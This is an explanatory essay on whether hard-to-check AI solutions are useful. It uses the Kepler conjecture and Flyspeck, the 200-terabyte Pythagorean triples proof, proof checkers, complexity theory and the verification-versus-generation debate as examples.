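# Does the difficulty of checking limit the usefulness of AI solutions to hard problems? The Kepler conjecture and the 200-terabyte proof

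## The argument from unverifiable solutions, and the two proofs it cites

Verification, in mathematics and computing, means finding out whether a proposed solution is right. For most of the history of mathematics, one person did this by reading another's work. That has become harder because computer programs, and lately AI systems, can produce solutions far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It takes up about 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, which is more than a person can take in, but a program has checked it.

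One pessimistic view of AI starts from cases like this. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A solution is useful only if we can tell that it is right.
2. Some of the solutions that machines find to hard problems are too hard for us to check.
3. So those solutions are of little use.
4. Nor can anyone train AI to produce good ones.

People rarely state all four together. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave the popular version, which is that an AI proof's usefulness is in doubt if nobody can fully understand it. The worry is older than current AI. *Are computers coming up with answers we cannot understand?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, passed on a report about a computer solution to the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones. The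 solution was as long as all of Wikipedia, and the report called it far too big for humans to confirm. The post also included a reply from the mathematician Gil Kalai, who said that if a second program using a different method gets the same result, the proof is probably right.

### What the premises require

The claim that a solution is useful only if we can tell it is right assumes that an answer of unknown correctness is worth close to nothing. The mathematician Terence Tao has said something close to this about science, where AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce. In an interview quoted by Hvylya, he said that generating hypotheses without verification is "just slop". The claim also depends on what counts as being able to tell. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede say that proof is distinctive because a reader can, in principle,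 check it alone without trusting anybody. A program's verdict may not meet that standard, but a reliable program's verdict could be enough if we only need very good grounds for belief.

The claim that some machine solutions are too hard for us to check similarly leaves "us" undefined. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, lists several kinds of verifier, including the single mathematician, the mathematical community, the mechanical proof checker and the mathematician working with a machine. A solution that a single mathematician has no hope of checking can be routine for a mathematician working with a machine. The claim also requires that the solution be hard to check, not just hard to find. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a filled grid in a minute, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives it as a standard case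 of a task much easier to verify than to solve.

The conclusion "So those solutions are of little use" follows only if the argument uses its words consistently. If "tell that it is right" means having good grounds for belief, while "check" means reading every line in person, then a solution could be too hard to check and we could still tell that it is right. In that case, the argument shows nothing about whether the solution is useful.

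The claim about training needs the most support. The method in question is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To show that nobody can train AI to produce good uncheckable solutions, one has to show both that no usable score exists for them and that skill learned on tasks with a usable score does not carry over. People who fear rapid AI progress tend to worry about how good AI will become at tasks that can be checked. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

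### Two proofs under one name

The proof of the Kepler conjecture and the 200-terabyte proof are separate results, eighteen years apart, about unrelated questions. The usual illustration of the argument mistakenly combines them into "the 200-terabyte proof of the Kepler conjecture".

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That stacking fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, on experimentalmath.info, describes it as 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results.

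The 200-terabyte proof is of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The theorem concerns whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Their proof is about 67,000 times the size of the Kepler files, and even the compressed version, at 68 gigabytes, is more than twenty times their size.

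The confusion between the two proofs is understandable. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, for example, names both in the same paragraph as successes for computers in mathematics. The Kepler proof also had a reputation for enormous length long before the other proof existed. Wilson Quarterly's *Monster Math* reported the mathematician Ian Stewart's estimate that just reading it would take about 30 years.

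This matters because the smaller proof was the one its referees could not fully certify. The journal gave it to a panel of twelve, who worked for years until, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, they "became exhausted and quit". *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) says the proof was finally published "without complete certification from the referees". For the 200-terabyte proof, Heule reports in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that three separate checking programs, each itself proved correct, have accepted it. So "the 200-terabyte Kepler proof", when offered as an example of a solution too big to check, combines the size of one proof with the refereeing problems of the other.

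A proof's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The two proofs differed in form. The Kepler referees had a long mathematical text and a set of programs, and rerunning the programs would not have settled whether the proof was correct. According to an account from the National Academies, the referees had to judge whether each program did what the text required. The triples proof is a list of tiny steps in a fixed format designed for machine checking.

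### Proofs, certificates and checkers

A *prose proof* is a proof written in ordinary mathematical language for people to read. Its author skips steps that an expert can fill in, relies on shared background, and quite often makes small mistakes. Aaronson says that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they roughly mean that they agree all the ideas are in place for a machine-verifiable version, and that only a lot of rote coding remains, which none of them intends to do.

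The rote coding produces a *formal proof*, which is written in a logical language and is so complete that a program can check every step. *Certificate* is a broader word for any data that comes with an answer and lets a program confirm the answer without finding it again. For example, a good red-and-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is a certificate, and a program can check it in about a second by looking up the colours of the three numbers in each Pythagorean triple. No single colouring can show that the numbers up to 7,825 have no good colouring, which is why that half of the theorem took the 200 terabytes.

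A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof or certificate. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) defines a checker for a logical theory T (a set of axioms and rules) as a function C(φ, π). The function takes a statement φ and a supposed proof π, and returns 1 if π is a valid proof of φ in T and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 means only that this π fails, since φ might still be true and might have another proof. The paper then shows that no fixed theory can certify every case in which an AI system complies with a given policy. This limits which true statements have proofs in T, but it doesn't make an existing proof any harder to check.

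A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The main ones here are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. They contain a lot of code that helps the user search for proofs, but errors in most of it can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because a small part called the *kernel* checks every logical step. Most of the later formal proof of the Kepler conjecture uses HOL Light, whose kernel Hales and colleagues describe as a few hundred lines long, with ten rules of inference and three axioms.

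Here is what a kernel does with a single step:

- Line 1: If 7,825 is divisible by 25, then 7,825 is divisible by 5.
- Line 2: 7,825 is divisible by 25.
- Line 3: 7,825 is divisible by 5. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)

Modus ponens is the rule that allows one to pass from "if X then Y" together with "X" to "Y". The checker looks up the rule and confirms that line 1 has the form "if X then Y", that line 2 matches the X symbol for symbol, and that line 3 matches the Y. It then accepts the step, without dividing anything by 5. If lines 2 and 3 were swapped, so that the proof went from "divisible by 5" to "divisible by 25", every line would still be true, but the checker would reject the step because the second line would no longer match the "if" part of the first. Wegner, in a newsletter on how such programs work, calls this purely syntactic pattern matching. Lines 1 and 2 also need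 support from earlier lines, and so on back to the axioms. Checking a long formal proof means repeating this operation many millions of times.

### Four questions in one

"Can we verify it?" can mean at least four different things, and a solution may do well on one and badly on another.

The three comparisons above show whether each step of a formal proof is valid, and the proof's length affects only the computing time needed. For a prose proof, or a mixture of prose and programs like the Kepler proof of 1998, people have to judge whether each step is valid.

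A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs, including soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Yampolskiy argues that this leads to an infinite regress, because we can trust a proof only as much as we trust its verifier, and that verifier needs a verifier of its own. Having a checker verify itself does not obviously help, since a bug could make it wrongly report that it is sound. In practice, people write several kernels independently, in different programming languages, and run them all on the same proof, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

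*Is the formal statement the one we meant?* A checker confirms that π proves φ. Whether φ says what people think it says is left for people to judge. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture does not contain the word "density". In plain words, it says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

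of the balls' centres. To see that this is the right claim, a reader has to do a little work. If the sphere contains N balls, their share of its volume is N/r³, ignoring those that stick out at the edge. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and as the sphere grows the second term, which covers the edge effects, shrinks to nothing. That takes a minute for oranges. It could take far longer for a theorem with pages of definitions behind it, or for a statement that some piece of software is safe.

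Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and grasp it as a whole, and the triples proof is plainly not surveyable. Oliver Kullmann, one of the three people who produced it, conceded in a news report that appears in the University of Texas at Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016) that the computation gives no underlying reason why the colouring becomes impossible and leaves unexplored whether the number 7,825 means anything.

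For the Riemann proof, the answers to these questions can differ widely. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities around Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, ran several independent checkers on the proof within a day and then certified "both the statement and the proof". That addresses validity, the soundness of the checkers and the meaning of the statement about as well as anyone currently can. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, that no human understands it yet. Landymore's doubt about usefulness rests on that lack of understanding. But the lack of understanding does not by itself establish the premise that we cannot tell whether the solution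 is right, and in this case we apparently can.

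## When checking a solution is easier than finding it

One half of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is much easier to check than the other. To confirm that a red-and-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 works, a program only has to check the roughly 9,500 Pythagorean triples in that range. Proving that no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825 means ruling out all 2^7,825 possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

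### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory is the study of how much computing time problems need. It deals with families of yes-or-no questions, because any single question has a trivially fast program, namely the one that prints the right answer. (Now that we know the triples theorem, "is there a good colouring of 1 to n?" has a fast program too: compare n with 7,825.) So consider a more general problem. Given any list of triples of numbers, is there a red-and-blue colouring in which no triple on the list is all one colour? Three classes of problem matter here:

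- **P** contains the problems that some program answers in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. No certificate may pass when the right answer is no.
- **coNP** contains the problems in which every no answer has such a certificate.

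The colouring problem is in NP, with the colouring itself as the certificate. The reverse question, whether every colouring of a given list fails, is in coNP. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove this for every such list.

Everything in P is also in NP and in coNP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with fast checks also has a fast solution. The colouring problem is NP-complete, which means a fast program for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists think there is no such program. Most also think NP and coNP differ, in which case no proof format gives a short proof for every list that has no good colouring.

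But a short certificate can exist without being obvious. A factor is enough to show that a number is not prime. It's less obvious how to show briefly that a number is prime, because that seems to require ruling out every possible factor. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) recounts that mathematicians have had short certificates for primes since the mid-1970s, and that in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a fast test that needs no certificate. Someone may still find a one-page proof of the result about 7,825.

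Sometimes people can check part of what they want to know. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, 855,597 units. Proving that no tour is shorter took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. But by June 2003 the researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one percent of the best. The remaining eleven months of proof were of almost no use to anyone who wanted to make the trip.

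### How long a proof can be

A formal proof is a certificate too, and if it spells out every step, the checking time is polynomial in the proof's length. (Lean's kernel also does calculations when it compares two expressions, so a short Lean proof can occasionally take very long to check.)

Finding a proof can be harder than checking one. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, because such a proof is a certificate for the answer yes and can be checked in time polynomial in n and the length of the statement. Trying every string of up to n symbols would settle the question, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

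Kurt Gödel raised this problem in a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, fifteen years before Stephen Cook's paper founded the theory of NP-completeness. Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

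Complexity theorists later joked about the same idea. After the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems in 2000, the theorists said that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, since one could use it to find the other six proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls this in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and adds that AI models now find such proofs although nobody has shown that P = NP.

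All of this assumes that a proof of manageable length exists. But for any computable function b, however fast it grows, some provable statement of m symbols has no proof of b(m) symbols or fewer. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by trying all the proofs up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

A proof's length also depends on the axioms. By Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function fixed in advance. To see how this can happen, let S be a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S of fewer than a googol symbols" (a googol is 10^100).

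1. Suppose S had a proof of G that short. Then G would be false, and S could prove that it is false by writing the short proof out and checking it. S would then prove both G and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. So G is true.
2. S can prove G, because there are only finitely many short proofs to rule out. But since G is true, any such proof needs at least a googol symbols.
3. Now add the axiom "S is consistent". In the new system, step 1 becomes a proof of G, and it is nowhere near a googol symbols long.

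Replacing the googol with a larger number makes the gap larger. So a theorem can be impractically long to prove in one system and manageable in another, but the shorter proof depends on an extra axiom that we have to trust.

Much simpler systems show the same effect. Resolution is a method of proof whose only rule is to conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes with at most one to a hole. A person can prove it in a line by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Cook had already shown in 1976 that polynomial-length proofs exist if the prover may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. Likewise, 200 terabytes is the length of one proof in one format, and the theorem may have a far shorter proof.

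### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but that autumn AI systems settled several questions close to it.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about a problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. (The colouring problem is a special case, since each triple gives the conditions "at least one is red" and "at least one is blue".) Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that for some fixed ε > 0 no program can solve 3SAT in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

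2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the constant that the O hides and take logarithms to base 2, the factor is still about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.31 for 2^1,024. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm searches through every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Anthropic's algorithm is little better in practice. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of its general type gains anything below about 2^6,000 variables. By comparison, the observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. So nobody can use this AI solution, even though a program has checked it, and the difficulty of checking is not the reason.

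Brunner and colleagues point out that an older, weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is still plausible. Under this hypothesis, no program solves such problems in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the input and ε is any positive constant. If it holds, the colouring problem, which they list as Positive NAE 3SAT, still needs nearly exponential time in the worst case.

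The other big result was a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms of the determinant have a minus sign. The determinant is easy to compute. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, which is more than any polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method needs about 2^n operations, so both bounds may be far too low.

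Experts disagree about whether these results mean a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The next day OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n × n grids grows roughly as n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and there are no good approaches to doing that.

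Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions the best-known obstacle to settling whether P equals NP. If all programs can consult an imaginary device called an oracle, then P equals NP with some oracles and differs from it with others. A proof method that works equally well whichever oracle is present therefore can't settle the question.

A proof of P ≠ NP would tell us little about checking. Problems in NP have fast checks by definition, and we still wouldn't know whether there is a short certificate when no colouring exists. A proof of P = NP would change more, because coNP would then also equal P, and a program could confirm in polynomial time that no colouring exists. But Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm could be too slow to use.

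### The halting example

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that problems in NP are a poor guide to how easy checking is in general, because their solutions are easy to check by definition. In his view, thinking about P versus NP justifies the belief that verifying is easier than generating only for problems where verification is easy. This is a much less impressive claim than the general one, which people who have thought a lot about P versus NP tend to believe.

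Wentworth's counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. A program that prints "hello" and stops is trivial to write, but Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program halts.

The example is correct, but it compares two different tasks, since the writer can choose one convenient program while the checker has to handle any program. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, and that once we fix the problem and allow any sound and complete kind of proof, checking is never harder than solving. The checker can accept an empty proof and run the solver's own method. The writer couldn't decide whether arbitrary programs halt either.

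Paul Christiano, whose early work helped establish the training of AI from human feedback, gave a more practical answer. If you ask for a program that halts and can't make sense of the one you get, you ask for another. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but you can say "could you make it taller?"

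Another commenter thought the writer in Wentworth's example had done only half the job, because the writer should also have supported the claim that the program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes a certain function, but checking a given proof that it does is routine. Such proofs are often short. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, the remainder of a divided by b), and stops when the second number is zero. To prove that the method always stops, it is enough to note that the second number gets smaller each time and can't go below zero.

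### What happens if the maker has to supply the proof

Asking the maker for a proof works best when the maker knows something that the checker doesn't. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and claims that the product has exactly two prime factors. There is no publicly known fast way to check this from the product alone, but checking is easy once the maker reveals the factors. If the maker needs to keep them secret, as in some kinds of encryption, they can still convince the checker with an interactive proof.

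Sending work back is less useful when the customer needs an answer about one particular thing. A customer who asks for a halting program might accept any one, but a proof about some other number won't help someone who wants to know whether the numbers up to 7,825 have a good colouring. The same goes for a bank that wants to know whether the software it already runs is secure. In these cases, sending work back helps only if a proof of manageable length exists and the maker can find it, and the results on proof length show that neither is guaranteed. The maker might have the right answer but no feasible way to demonstrate it.

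A strict demand for proofs also rules out some good solutions. Suppose a checker accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it halts on every input. We can list all the programs the checker would ever accept as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, assuming for simplicity that each takes a number and returns a number. We can then define a new program d that, on input n, runs fₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. Since every fₙ halts, d halts too. But d differs from f₁ on input 1, from f₂ on input 2, and so on down the list, so the checker, however good, accepts no program that does what d does.

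This probably matters very little in practice, because programs like d are contrived. The proof assistant Rocq already accepts only functions that it can verify will halt, yet Xavier Leroy and colleagues used it to write most of CompCert, a C compiler, and to prove that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

Security is a harder case. One attack is enough to show that a piece of software is insecure, but showing that it is secure means ruling out every attack, much as proving that no colouring exists means ruling out every colouring. Wentworth argued that checking becomes hard precisely when a claim covers all possible inputs and an adversary may be choosing them, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software but thought that this mattered less than it seems. Finding a hole may be hard,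 but confirming a reported one is usually easy, and if necessary the finder can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack. AI systems can therefore look for flaws while people judge the reports. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once they were pointed out.

A commenter objected that this process never establishes that the software is free of flaws, which is what people want to know. An AI system reports a flaw, someone fixes it, and the system reports another. This seems right to me, but people rarely need certainty to delegate work. If a capable attacker searches for flaws and finds none, that is evidence that the software is secure, and the evidence is stronger the more capable the attacker is. It is weak if whoever wrote the software is much better at hiding flaws than the attacker is at finding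 them. The alternative is a formal proof that the software meets a written specification. A program can check the proof, but somebody must still judge whether the specification captures what people mean by "secure".

Christiano's suggestion of sending work back also requires a check that almost never passes bad work. Suppose one in a thousand of a maker's programs is good, and a reviewer approves every good program but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 programs, the reviewer approves all 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so about ten in eleven of the approved programs are bad. Asking for another attempt after each rejection doesn't improve these odds. A sound proof checker eliminates the wrong approvals, so the rejections only take up time.

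## The Kepler conjecture: a proof its referees could not finish checking

The referees of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture could not find a mistake in it, but they could not approve it either. Thomas Hales and a large team then kept the proof's strategy, rewrote almost everything else, and relied on computers instead of people to check it. The computers finished checking the new proof in 2014.

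The grocers' pyramid fills π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. It consists of flat layers, and each new layer can rest in either of two sets of hollows in the layer beneath. Every sequence of choices gives the same density, so infinitely many other packings are as dense as the pyramid, and the theorem is only that none is denser.

### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

Hales and Samuel Ferguson first had to reduce a question about infinitely many balls to one about a few. The obvious way is to give each ball all the space that is closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. This isn't enough on its own to prove the conjecture, because some balls can fill more of their regions than the 74.05% that each ball fills in the grocers' packing. If twelve balls touch a thirteenth in the right arrangement, the middle one's region is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about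 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, so balls elsewhere must have more room to spare, and a proof has to take this into account. Hales and Ferguson did this by cutting space up in a more complicated way, and Hales recalls that much of their effort went into designing the pieces.

The formal proof uses a different way of cutting up space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. It leads to a claim about small clusters that is easy to state. Take balls of radius 1 and pick one as the centre. Any other ball whose centre is at a distance t from the central one, with t between 2 and 2.52, scores

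(2.52 − t) / 0.52.

A ball that touches the central one scores 1, a ball whose center is 2.26 radii from the central ball's center scores a half, and a ball 2.52 or more radii away scores nothing. The claim is that the total never exceeds 12. In the grocers' packing, every ball touches twelve others and the rest are out of range, so the total is exactly 12. The dodecahedral arrangement also scores 12, so it is no longer an obstacle. Hales and colleagues say it is enough to consider clusters of at most 15 balls around the central one.

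To prove the claim, they supposed that some cluster scores more than 12 and derived a contradiction in three steps:

1. They described the cluster by a graph, which has a point for each outer ball and lines between certain neighbours. The graph of any cluster that scored more than 12 would have to satisfy a long list of conditions, and they called graphs that satisfy them "tame". One condition is that every face of the graph has between three and six sides.
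2. A computer program listed the tame graphs. The list has 18,762 entries.
3. For each graph, they wrote down conditions on the distances and angles in a cluster with that graph, and used linear programming to show that no cluster can meet them all.

Linear programming handles conditions in which the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together. The geometry of balls produces more complicated conditions, so the team replaced each nonlinear expression with a new unknown. In their small example, the conditions are x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. They replace x² with y and keep only one fact about how y depends on x, which is that y ≥ 4. Then x + y has to be at most 3 and at least 6, which is impossible, so the original conditions were impossible too.

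Dropping information can also make impossible conditions look possible, as happened with about half of the graphs. The software then split the problem into cases, such as "x is at most a" and "x is at least a", and tried again. This produced a total of 43,078 linear programs. Each has a certificate, a list of multipliers. If you multiply each condition by its multiplier and add up the results, the unknowns cancel and leave a false inequality, such as 0 ≤ −0.2974 in one of the team's examples. Ordinary optimisation software can search for the multipliers, and nobody has to trust it because the proof assistant does the adding up itself.

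The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities about the geometry, with at most six unknowns each. An inequality has to hold at every point in a range, so testing sample points doesn't prove it. Interval arithmetic calculates with whole ranges of numbers instead. For example, suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. On that range arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which doesn't prove that it is positive. Cutting the range in half gives better bounds. Between 1 and 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01. Between 1.5 and 2, the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. Hales and colleagues used sharper approximations to reduce the amount of cutting, but still ended up with more than 23,000 separate inequalities.

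The 1998 proof had the same outline but different contents. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count 5,128 graphs, about 100,000 linear programs and about a thousand inequalities in it. The graphs included those of the grocers' packing and its best-known rival because both packings are optimal. Every other graph represented a possible counterexample that Hales and Ferguson had to exclude.

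### What the referees checked

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof. Most journals send a paper to one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed twelve, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. They started in 1999 and did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University.

The manuscript was hard to read. *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006) describes it as five papers that resembled lab reports, each with slightly different notation and definitions. MacPherson asked for a more polished version, but Hales and Ferguson didn't want to spend another year on it.

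The programs were even harder to check. Hales had posted more than 50,000 lines in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages, and Ferguson had written 137,000 lines of C, many of them copies of one another. Computers of the mid-1990s could barely do the calculations, so the two had optimised the code heavily, often without explaining how in comments. The proof depended on thousands of runs of many different programs. Hales had labelled the calculations, but searching the website for one of the labels, CALC-821707685, would have found nothing.

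The referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs. They also tested particular assertions in detail, and all of these were essentially correct. They did not read all of the code or go through its inputs and outputs. In the 2009 revision, Hales and colleagues say the referees took only "a passing glance" at the more than 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs. If that program had missed a graph, the proof would have been incomplete.

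Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was sound. Szpiro dates this to July 2002, and experimentalmath.info to 2003. MacPherson then wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* says that more than four years passed before the referees began in earnest, but this is hard to reconcile with a three-year seminar and a report by 2003 at the latest.

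At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, MacPherson said that wherever the referees looked, things were as Hales had said, but "it was too hard to look at the whole thing" (Thomas 2004, *Welcome to the maths lab*). He also quoted Ian Stewart's remark that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles *War and Peace*, while Hales's resembles a telephone directory.

Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt, so 99% certainty from twelve experts was not enough. They also had reason to be cautious, because a journal had published a 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang in 1993 and other mathematicians soon found errors in it.

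### What the *Annals* printed

The editors first planned to attach a note to the paper stating that parts of it had proved impossible to check, but they eventually left it out. In November 2005 they printed an abridged version, which the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* describes as "a mere hundred-something pages". Another journal, *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

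The *Annals* also changed its policy. According to Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board*, the journal will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part as usual. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors tried to prevent errors, for example by using interval arithmetic to limit rounding errors, clear code and consistency checks to avoid programming errors, and repeated calculations to catch computer faults. The authors must also supply the code, its documentation and its output, which the journal keeps online.

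The 1998 proof would have done well on some of these points. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic throughout, and each wrote a separate program for the inequalities so that they could compare results. But the proof would have done badly on clarity of code.

Thomas compares the policy to the way scientists treat experiments, where referees look at the method and others try to replicate the result. The policy seems a reasonable response to a proof nobody can read in full, but it lowers the standard, because a referee who approves of the precautions has reason to think errors are unlikely but still doesn't know whether the calculation is right. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on replication and ask that independent researchers be able to examine all the relevant calculations.

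### Flyspeck

Hales wanted to do without referees altogether. In January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, which he called Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team finished on 10 August 2014. The paper has 22 authors, and the main groups worked in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Hales had predicted that the project would take about 20 work-years, and he later estimated that it had taken 20. The proof runs to about half a million lines.

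Hales distinguishes "scribes", who formalise a proof exactly as they find it, from "revisionists", who improve it first, and he calls himself a revisionist. Until shortly before the end of the project, he always found it a better use of his time to rewrite the mathematics than to formalise what was already there. As he spelled out the details of the old way of cutting up space, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Marchal's method made the text much shorter but brought more cases and longer calculations. The number of graphs the program had to go through along the way rose from about 20 million to about 2 billion. A shorter text with so much more calculation would have been far worse for a human referee, but it was better for a computer.

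The team divided the proof into four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Checking the inequalities took so long because HOL Light did not use the processor's own arithmetic. Its kernel had to prove the result of each addition or multiplication from the rules of logic. Alexey Solovyev, who did this part, built large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light so that it could look up results. The calculation ran on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014, and a second run at Radboud University that October gave identical results.

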